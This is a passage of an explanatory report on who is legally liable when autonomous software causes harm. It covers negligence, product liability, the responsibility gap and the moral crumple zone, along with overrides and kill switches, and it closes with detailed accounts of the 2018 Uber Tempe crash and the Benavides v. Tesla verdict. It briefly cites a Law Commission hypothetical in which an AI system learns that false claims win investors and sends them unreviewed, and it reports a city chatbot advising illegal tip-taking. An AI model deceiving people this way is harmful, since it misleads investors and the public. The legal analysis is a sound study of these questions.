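# Who is liable when autonomous software causes harm: accountability gaps, kill switches and human oversight

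## How the law assigns responsibility for harm done by software

Software now drives cars, places trades, reads medical scans and sends emails without a person directing each step. When it causes harm, courts mostly apply rules developed for carelessness, faulty goods and criminal intent, which can hold only people and organisations responsible. Someone who is injured by a driverless van or loses savings through an automated adviser must therefore work out whom to sue and what to prove.

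When software causes harm, there are usually three parties who might be liable. The developer is the organisation that designs and builds the software or AI model. The deployer uses it in its own business or service. The operator is the individual who supervises it while it runs, such as a safety driver or a pilot. One company can be both developer and deployer, and the developer may rely on a dozen suppliers. English and American law use mostly the same terms to assign liability, but the details differ between the two systems and among US states.

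### What the victim has to prove

If the victim has a contract with the company, the contract will often settle who is liable. A pedestrian has no such contract, so her main legal option is a claim in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. She has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable firm would have, that the breach caused her injury, and that an injury of that kind was foreseeable. If a company's own tests show that its delivery robots fail to detect small children, but it keeps using them on the pavement and one knocks a child down, all four elements are probably present.

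In the United States, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as the legal publication Lawfare explains. To decide whether a company has breached that duty, courts look to industry standards, research and official guidance, according to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents. On causation, courts first ask whether the injury would have happened without the breach. Even if it would not have, a defendant can escape liability if something unconnected intervened, according to *AI and the Law* (2025) by the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales. The victim must show that her account is more likely true than not.

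Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm from a defective product. A claim depends more on the product's defects than on anyone's conduct. A robot lawnmower whose camera software cannot tell a foot from grass would be a natural case. In July 2026 a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos published the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding account of how existing law applies. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the panel's conclusion that the country's product liability statute typically covers AI only inside a physical product. Most standalone software falls outside the statute, which leaves a large gap in English law, though the Law Commission is reviewing the rule.

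That English statute imposes strict liability, which does not depend on proof of carelessness. American courts also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. A law would be strict if it made the owner of a cargo drone pay for any damage it caused by falling, however well the owner had maintained it. People still disagree about whether legislatures should extend strict liability to AI in general.

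Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed, typically an employer's for an employee. A bank pays when its clerk carelessly approves a fraudulent transfer that an AI agent has prepared, even if the bank hired, trained and supervised the clerk impeccably. But nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system itself does, as SCL notes, because the system is not a person and cannot commit a wrong. If the bank replaces the clerk with software that makes the same mistake, the victim therefore has to show that the people who chose, tested or watched the software were careless.

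In a criminal case, a prosecutor brings the charges and must prove them beyond reasonable doubt, including, for most offences, a state of mind such as knowledge or intent. An executive who orders staff to switch off a warehouse robot's collision sensors, knowing that people work beside it, could face prosecution if it kills someone. Regulators can impose penalties even when nobody has been harmed. A financial regulator might fine a broker whose trading software lacked the required controls even if no client lost money. If clients did lose money, the fine would not normally go to them.

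### When one of the defendants cannot pay

A victim who proves fault may still be unable to collect full damages. Suppose a court finds that a $10 million loss is 60% the developer's fault, 30% the deployer's and 10% the operator's, and the developer is insolvent. How much the victim can collect depends on a general liability rule that isn't specific to software. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* describes two versions of this rule. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim could collect $4 million from the deployer and operator combined. Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the entire harm, so the victim could collect the full $10 million from either of them, but no more than that in total.

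| | Share of fault | Pays under several-only liability | Pays if the victim collects everything from the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (insolvent) | 60% | $0 | $0 |
| Deployer | 30% | $3 million | $10 million |
| Operator | 10% | $1 million | $0 |
| Victim receives | | $4 million | $10 million |

The victim bears the developer's $6 million share under the several-only rule, while the deployer bears it under the joint rule. The deployer can normally ask the others to reimburse their shares, but it will get nothing from the developer and at most $1 million from the operator, so it ends up paying at least $9 million despite being only 30% at fault. Kennedys, a law firm that defends such claims, warns that the joint rule often surprises American defendants whose share of fault seems nominal. The victim could also sue the operator for the full amount, but an individual operator seldom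 has the money, and if she is the deployer's employee, the deployer is probably vicariously liable for her share anyway.

The joint rule looks harsh on the deployer, but in partial support of it, the Law Commission of Ontario points out that defendants usually know better than the victim who else contributed to a loss, and that a defendant who faces the whole bill has a reason to bring the others into the lawsuit. This argument is especially strong for software, because the records are on the companies' servers. The commission also stresses that the rule applies only once the victim has proved a wrong against the particular defendant. Proving that wrong is the hard part when the software is autonomous.

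### Why software strains these rules

Many organisations can contribute to one AI system. The Law Commission gives the example of a healthcare provider that buys a diagnostic tool. A contractor adapts a general-purpose model from one firm, a specialist prepares the training data, and another company writes the surrounding software. The provider owes its patients a duty of care, but it may have used the tool exactly as intended. The data specialist may have contributed far more to a wrong diagnosis, but it is so remote from the patient that it is unclear whether it owed her a duty at all. Long supply chains are an old problem for the law. In the negligence case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the maker of a bottle of ginger beer with a snail in it was liable although the drinker had never dealt with the company. AI agents increase the scale of the problem. In an interview for *Who Is Accountable for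 the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes one person's task spreading across thousands of software subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what did which part.

Software can also behave in ways that nobody chose. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal, though no one at City Hall had instructed it to say so. The Law Commission considers a hypothetical household robot that passes an enormous number of tests and meets every standard, but then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The developer probably could not argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because the victim need only show that this kind of harm was a foreseeable risk, and a machine that moves around a home might foreseeably hurt a child. But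 if the developer took every reasonable precaution, the claim fails because the developer has not breached its duty.

The taskforce reached a similar view on foreseeability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable when AI acts autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce expected makers of general-purpose models to be less exposed than careless users or makers of narrow applications. Few cases have yet tested any of this. The Commission raises the opposite concern, that if everyone expects AI to do unexpected things, every harm from it might count as foreseeable and the requirement would no longer rule out any claims.

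Evidence is another obstacle. To show that a particular failure caused the harm, a victim may need to know why the software acted as it did, but the developer may guard the technical details as trade secrets. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin offender challenged a sentence based partly on a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its method secret. The state's supreme court rejected the challenge. Even full disclosure might not help much with a modern AI model, since its own engineers often cannot explain a given output. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, this opacity has led many scholars to conclude that victims will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a defect.

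Others are less pessimistic. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts have long had to decide cases without knowing whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. That doctrine lets a court infer a defect from how a product failed, without evidence of which part was at fault. It would ease the burden on victims considerably, but American courts would first have to adopt it for negligence cases.

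Finally, software is not a legal person, which matters most where the law requires a guilty mind. English law makes it an offence to induce someone to invest by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors, learns that false claims win more business, and sends them without any employee reading them. A salesman who did this deliberately could go to prison. But the software cannot commit a crime, and the employees did not know about the claims. The company is guilty only if it knew they were false or unreasonably took a known risk, so possibly nobody has committed an offence.

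### The responsibility gap

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility, control and foresight. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the classic argument, which starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do, which gives the user control over it. A user who follows the manual is therefore responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is.

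Machines that learn upset this arrangement, for reasons that Matthias sets out in five premises:

1. As programming moves from hand-written code to neural networks, and then to programs that other programs generate, programmers lose control over the product and can no longer check it for errors.
2. The machine's behaviour comes to depend on the surroundings in which it works as well as on its original program.
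3. To cope with changing surroundings the machine has to keep learning while in use, and learning by trial and error means making mistakes while in use.
4. In a growing number of situations no human expert can supervise the machine. It may have information that the human lacks, it may work too fast and with too many variables, or a supervisor may simply cost too much.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because programs simple enough to verify cannot do the same jobs.

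Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for what machines that learn do, and that moral practice and legislation need another answer. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it.

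Many current AI models learn only when their developers train them before release or retrain them later, not while in use, so they do not make quite the trial-and-error mistakes that Matthias had in mind. But if anything, programmers have less control than they did in 2004, and supervision is harder.

Herbosch argues that many deployers of AI agents actively choose whether to rely on the technology and how much. A doctor using a diagnostic system, for example, can check every output, a sample or none. Although she cannot control what the system produces, she can limit the damage a bad output does. On this view, her responsibility should increase with how much the developer has told her about the system's limits, and a patient who never agreed to its use should have a claim against both doctor and developer.

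Matthias anticipated some of this, conceding in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calling that "a different point". The argument here depends mostly on the fifth premise, because choosing to deploy a risky machine is hard to condemn if there was no safer way to do the job. There may well be no safer way to operate a vehicle on Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. That claim is much less convincing for another of Matthias's examples, a robot pet that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child.

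The reply therefore rebuts the claim that nobody had any control, but it does not close the accountability gap entirely, because a decision to deploy can be reasonable and still lead to someone's injury. Where no one was at fault and no strict liability rule applies, the victim bears the loss. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's phrase for this, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The Law Commission observes that victims already bear the loss from some harms caused by people. The remaining disagreement is over whether the victim should bear it when a company profits from the machine.

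### The moral crumple zone

The opposite error is to blame someone too readily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) defines a moral crumple zone as a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. Here, blaming the nearest person protects the technology's reputation instead.

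Elish's main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two fairly junior pilots, used to monitoring highly automated Airbuses, suddenly had to fly one by hand. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The design made things worse because neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning also stopped once the plane's angle became extreme, and started again whenever someone correctly lowered the nose. French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training among the causes. American headlines focused on the pilots, and few readers would have learned that Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft.

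US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So if the handover fails, only the pilot is left to blame.

The pilots were still partly at fault. Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover, but argues that they received too much of the blame. The evidence concerns press coverage and official reports, and Elish expressly leaves legal liability aside, so it cannot show that courts divide fault unfairly. Some automated systems also fail without producing a crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer and its software. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already looked into the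 cause. A sudden, heavily publicised accident with a person at the controls, such as the Uber test car's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018, gives the public someone to blame well before engineers have reported on the cause.

### Supervising, overriding and stopping

Whether a person deserves the blame depends on what that person could have done, and "a person was in control" can mean several things. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order supplies. Human oversight means that people monitor the system and can intervene in it. A purchasing manager provides oversight if she reads the orders as they go out and has the power to act on what she sees. An override lets her replace the system's action with her own while it keeps running, for instance by changing one order. A kill switch stops the system altogether, whether she or an automatic alarm triggers it. A pre-set limit is a threshold, fixed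 in advance, that blocks the system without waiting for a human decision, such as a rule at the hospital's bank that rejects any order above $20,000.

Overrides, kill switches and pre-set limits require different things of people. An override is useful only if the manager notices the error in time and knows the right answer. She can use a kill switch without knowing the right answer, but stopping has to be safe, and a hospital can't safely go long without sending out orders. A pre-set limit needs nobody's attention on the day, but someone must have guessed correctly, months earlier, what a dangerous order would look like.

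An override can also do harm. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a blocked water supply triggered an automatic shutdown, and backup pumps started as designed. A valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so according to Elish the operators concluded that there was too much water and switched the pumps off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. The operators could switch off a safety system, but in Elish's judgement they had too little information and authority to correct what had gone wrong.

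Human oversight can fail even when the instruments are good, because supervisors tend to pay less attention to an automated system that usually works. This is called automation complacency. The Law Commission describes operators who begin to assume that the system is infallible and monitor it less. It distinguishes this from automation bias, where people trust the system's output over other sources of information. If researchers have documented for decades that attention fades, a company that deploys a system and relies on one person's attention would struggle to argue, in defence of a negligence claim, that the lapse was unforeseeable.

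In a car with driver assistance, software helps to steer, brake or accelerate, but a human driver has to keep watching the road and remains responsible for the driving. With automated driving, software does all of the driving, at least on some roads or in some conditions, and nobody in the car has to watch. British legislation assigns liability differently in the two cases. According to Interface, once a vehicle is driving itself, responsibility moves from the person inside it to the manufacturer or software developer. A test car with a safety driver fits neither category well, because the software does all of the driving but a person still has to watch it, through long hours in which almost nothing goes wrong.

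## Tempe, 2018: the Uber test car and its safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving software, so Uber was both the software's developer and its deployer. Uber employed the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, to watch the road from the driver's seat and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez over the death, according to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024).

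### The last 5.6 seconds

The car logged in detail what its software was doing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
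|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
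| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from how objects of that class usually behave, but it discarded the past positions each time the classification changed. Herzberg was in view of the sensors for more than five seconds, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and after every change it treated her as a new object. It usually predicted that a new object would stay where it was. When a classification lasted long enough to yield some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist normally would.

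At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (a loss of about 16 mph every second) or braking that built up faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the software did not brake for the first second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. Uber had added it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

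The software did not alert Vasquez when the one-second delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, an alarm sounded and the software started to slow the car gently. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

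### Whether braking could have saved her

Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so a car travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and braking at 7 m/s² needs 19.3² ÷ 14, or about 27 metres, to stop. The logged speeds imply that about 22 metres remained, so the software could no longer avoid a collision within its limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if doing so would only make a collision less severe.

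Hard braking would still have greatly reduced the speed of the impact. After 22.3 metres of braking at 7 m/s², the car's speed would have been √(19.3² − 14 × 22.3), or about 7.8 metres per second. That is roughly 17 mph instead of 39, and a pedestrian is far more likely to survive being hit at the lower speed.

This figure is a best case, because it ignores Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, which was 5 m/s² per second. At that rate the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left. With that limit, the car would have hit Herzberg at between 31 and 35 mph, depending on how much it was already slowing. Removing the one-second pause would therefore have achieved fairly little unless Uber had also let the brakes act faster.

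A much better chance came earlier, at 2.6 seconds.

| | 2.6 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left | about 50 m | about 22 m |
| Distance needed at 7 m/s², applied at once | 28 m | 27 m |
| Distance needed if braking builds up at Uber's limit | 42 m | 40 m |

The car could have stopped metres short of Herzberg 2.6 seconds before impact if it had braked then, even under Uber's restrictive settings. But the software had just reclassified her as a bicycle, lost her tracking history again and predicted that she would stay out of the car's way.

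### How the operator became the only safeguard

The software was experimental, and Uber had to expect that it would sometimes make errors about what it detected. The NTSB accepted this, and also that a pause before braking might be technically reasonable. It mainly criticized Uber for removing the other protections that might have caught such an error.

Volvo sells the XC90 with a system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave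 her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But a British organisation, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

Uber's software also made no allowance for jaywalkers. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian and tracked their movement. Yet Uber's training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If Herzberg's family had sued for negligence, Uber could hardly have argued that a pedestrian crossing there was unforeseeable.

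Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the recording by installing a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. In the NTSB's view, the second person had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the first to do the job properly. The remaining operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

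A camera in each car filmed the operator, so Uber could have checked whether operators were paying attention, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct, so this count is a poor measure of how common phone use was, but Uber clearly knew that it happened. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

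Nobody outside the company was monitoring the tests either. Arizona required a developer to file a statement only if it tested cars with nobody inside. A test car with an operator on board had to meet the same conditions as ordinary traffic. Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

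### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, it had reversed most of these decisions. Two people rode in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for jaywalking. Uber removed the one-second pause, let braking build up four times as fast, and had the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision.

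Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on. Engineers moved Uber's radars to a different frequency and worked out which system should take priority. Uber had given the conflict between the two systems as its reason for disabling Volvo's, but solving it took nine months at most. That would help anyone arguing that a reasonable company would have solved it before putting the cars on public roads.

Uber's simulation suggested that the new software would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also reported that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms. But it tested this at no more than 25 mph, and the car in Tempe was travelling at almost twice that speed, at which the original worry about false alarms may have been more reasonable.

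### What Vasquez was doing

Uber's rules required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, but the camera in Vasquez's car shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In about the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. On her previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. Her final look down began 6 seconds before the impact, just before the sensors first detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds.

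The NTSB concluded that Vasquez was looking at her personal phone, on which a television show was streaming throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's records show no activity at the time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said instead that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

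No trial ever settled what Vasquez was looking at. If her lawyers were right, she was neglecting the road for something work-related, and Uber would look worse. The streaming records fit either version because they cannot show where she was looking. The earlier claim about the tablet makes her account harder to believe.

### Who answered for the death

The NTSB said the "probable cause" was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because of the methamphetamine in her blood.

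These findings had no direct legal force. The board does not assign blame or liability, and a federal statute prohibits using its reports in civil suits for damages. If Herzberg's family had gone to court, they would have needed to prove the facts again from other evidence, much of which Uber held. But people easily read "probable cause" as a verdict. NHPR, for instance, reported that the board had found that Vasquez's lapse was the "main cause" of the crash.

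Uber faced no criminal charges. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* points out that her office did not explain why. It is therefore unclear whether she thought the evidence was weak or the offences did not fit a company whose engineers and managers had each made part of the decision. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Wamsley, in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, that the letter did not exonerate Uber and revealed little about developers' liability in future cases. Prosecutors could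 still have charged individual managers, but Vasquez remained the only defendant.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family shortly after the crash. The family probably had a strong claim even without blaming the software, because Uber would normally have been vicariously liable for Vasquez's failure to watch the road. Herzberg's husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe over a decorative brick path on the central reservation, which they said invited people to cross there. The city later removed the path.

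The settlement spared the family a lawsuit, but it meant no court examined Uber's design. Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, call this a missed opportunity to test important questions of civil liability for AI in safety-critical systems.

Polk had advised Maricopa County to have an expert establish what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that, with no second employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and the offence could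 become a misdemeanour if she completed it.

### Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone

Vasquez was the only party held criminally liable. Whether that made her a moral crumple zone, in Elish's sense, depends on how much control she had, which depends mostly on what an attentive person in her seat could have done.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or at least reduced its force. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was 74 metres away and Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's. From there an attentive driver would normally have been looking in her direction, and nothing blocked the view. The board calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time.

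If anything, 1.9 seconds looks cautious. Police tests showed that the SUV could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which is harder than the software was allowed to brake. At that rate, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph. A driver could have started braking more than half a second later than the board assumed and still stopped before reaching Herzberg. Even full braking that took effect one second before the impact would have cut the collision speed to less than 15 mph.

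Marc Green, a human-factors expert, rejects the board's conclusion. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that very few people supervising such a car would have avoided the collision even if they had been looking at the road. Herzberg wore dark clothes, approached from the side and appeared where nobody expected a pedestrian. He adds that supervising a car differs from driving one. People who have watched a reliable machine for hours react more slowly, and some research suggests they need up to seven seconds to take over.

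This objection has some force, because the NTSB asked how an attentive driver would have responded. A driver brakes on seeing a pedestrian, but an operator first has to decide whether the software has noticed her too, and Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent. That delay could easily last a second or two. The evidence on visibility is also less solid than it looks, because the officer who spotted a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet (194 metres) away in the police test was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there.

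Still, Green goes too far in concluding that looking away "had no effect on the outcome". That would be true only if an attentive operator would have failed to slow the car significantly. Vasquez looked up with about one second left and still started to steer. With three more seconds she would very likely have braked, and even a modest reduction in speed might have given Herzberg time to finish walking out of the car's path. The board's cautious wording, "avoid the crash or mitigate the impact", seems right.

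So Vasquez had considerably more control than the pilots of Flight 447, who faced confusing instruments and an emergency they had barely trained for. Because she had a clear windscreen, a working brake and an explicit rule against using her phone, she wasn't simply a scapegoat.

But an operator can use an override only while she is paying attention, and Uber had more influence over Vasquez's attention than she did. Green argues that she felt comfortable looking away because she had already completed the route about 73 times without disaster. The NTSB largely agrees, describing her distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and noting that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber could have planned for this by keeping a second person in the car or watching the footage it already had. Seven of the board's 19 findings criticise Uber's decisions before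 the crash, and only two concern Vasquez's inattention.

Green therefore finds it astonishing that the board still named her as the probable cause. He attributes the choice to accident investigators' tendency to pick the last person who could have prevented the outcome. He also accuses the board of applying that test inconsistently, since Herzberg's step into the lane and the software's failure were just as close in time to the impact. He considers the major causes to be Uber's failure to guard against complacency and Herzberg's decision to cross. The board's choice is much easier to defend if "probable cause" means only the last failure by someone with a duty to prevent the crash than if it is a ranking of blame.

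*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* draws a similar distinction between legal and moral responsibility. It accepts that Vasquez may have been legally liable, but doubts that Uber supported her well enough for her to be morally responsible for the crash. That is too generous to someone who spent a third of the drive looking away from the road. The crumple zone idea describes how punishment was distributed better than it describes Vasquez's conduct. She was at fault, but the criminal case considered her few seconds of inattention, not the months of decisions that had made them so dangerous. Because Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty, no court had to decide how to divide the fault between them.

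## Key Largo, 2019: a jury divides fault between a driver and Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found an inattentive driver, George McGee, 67% responsible for a death and Tesla 33% responsible. The jury in the case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. No court had divided fault between the driver and the company that made the software after the Tempe crash. According to Insurance Journal, the verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Tesla has appealed.

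McGee was supervising the software much as Rafaela Vasquez had in Tempe, but he owned the car, and no company had hired or trained him. Tesla was therefore not vicariously liable for his mistakes. To win damages from Tesla, the victims had to show that something was wrong with the car or its warnings.

### The crash

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the undisputed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his 2019 Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control kept a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, while Autosteer kept the car in its lane. The car also had collision warnings and automatic emergency braking.

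Away from major highways, Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph. McGee overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph, while Autopilot kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign, and a Chevrolet Tahoe was parked beyond the junction. The Tesla's sensors detected the sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, for no recorded reason, and showed a visual alert that the driver was unlikely to see while looking at the floor. At 62 mph, the car was then about 46 metres from the Tahoe and would have needed about 55 metres to stop under firm braking at 7 m/s².

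The Tesla pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. She died and he suffered severe injuries. The two sides never agreed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

An attentive driver could easily have stopped. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds of travel at his speed, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

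### What McGee knew about his duties

Each time a driver switched on Autosteer, the screen displayed an instruction to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. In the owner's manual, Tesla restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". The parties disputed whether McGee had read the manual, but he testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that he, not Autopilot, had to respond to stop signs and red lights.

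McGee also testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. So he understood he was legally responsible for the driving, but overestimated how much the software would do if he failed.

Tesla had plenty of evidence that McGee supervised Autopilot poorly. When a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, Autopilot locked him out, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often cleared them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On his final drive he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have brought another. Tesla recorded all this but did not give him extra training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

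### The missing safeguards

The plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon, made four claims. Bloom dismissed the claims for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial, which left two strict liability claims, design defect and failure to warn.

Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risks and show that the product is not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiffs proposed three design changes.

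| | The 2019 Model S | The plaintiffs' alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Where Autopilot works | Many roads, including rural two-lane roads | Only the kinds of road it was designed for ("geofencing") |
| How the car checks attention | Senses hands on the wheel | Watches the driver with a camera |
| What it brakes for automatically | Obstacles in its lane | Obstacles outside its lane as well |

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car can be foolproof. It said tests of the most advanced 2019 vehicles had shown that none could have avoided a crash at his speed. This matters because Florida juries must consider the state of the art when the product was made, not when the accident happened. Tesla's argument is a good one on braking, especially as one of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, never firmly said that the emergency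 brakes should have activated.

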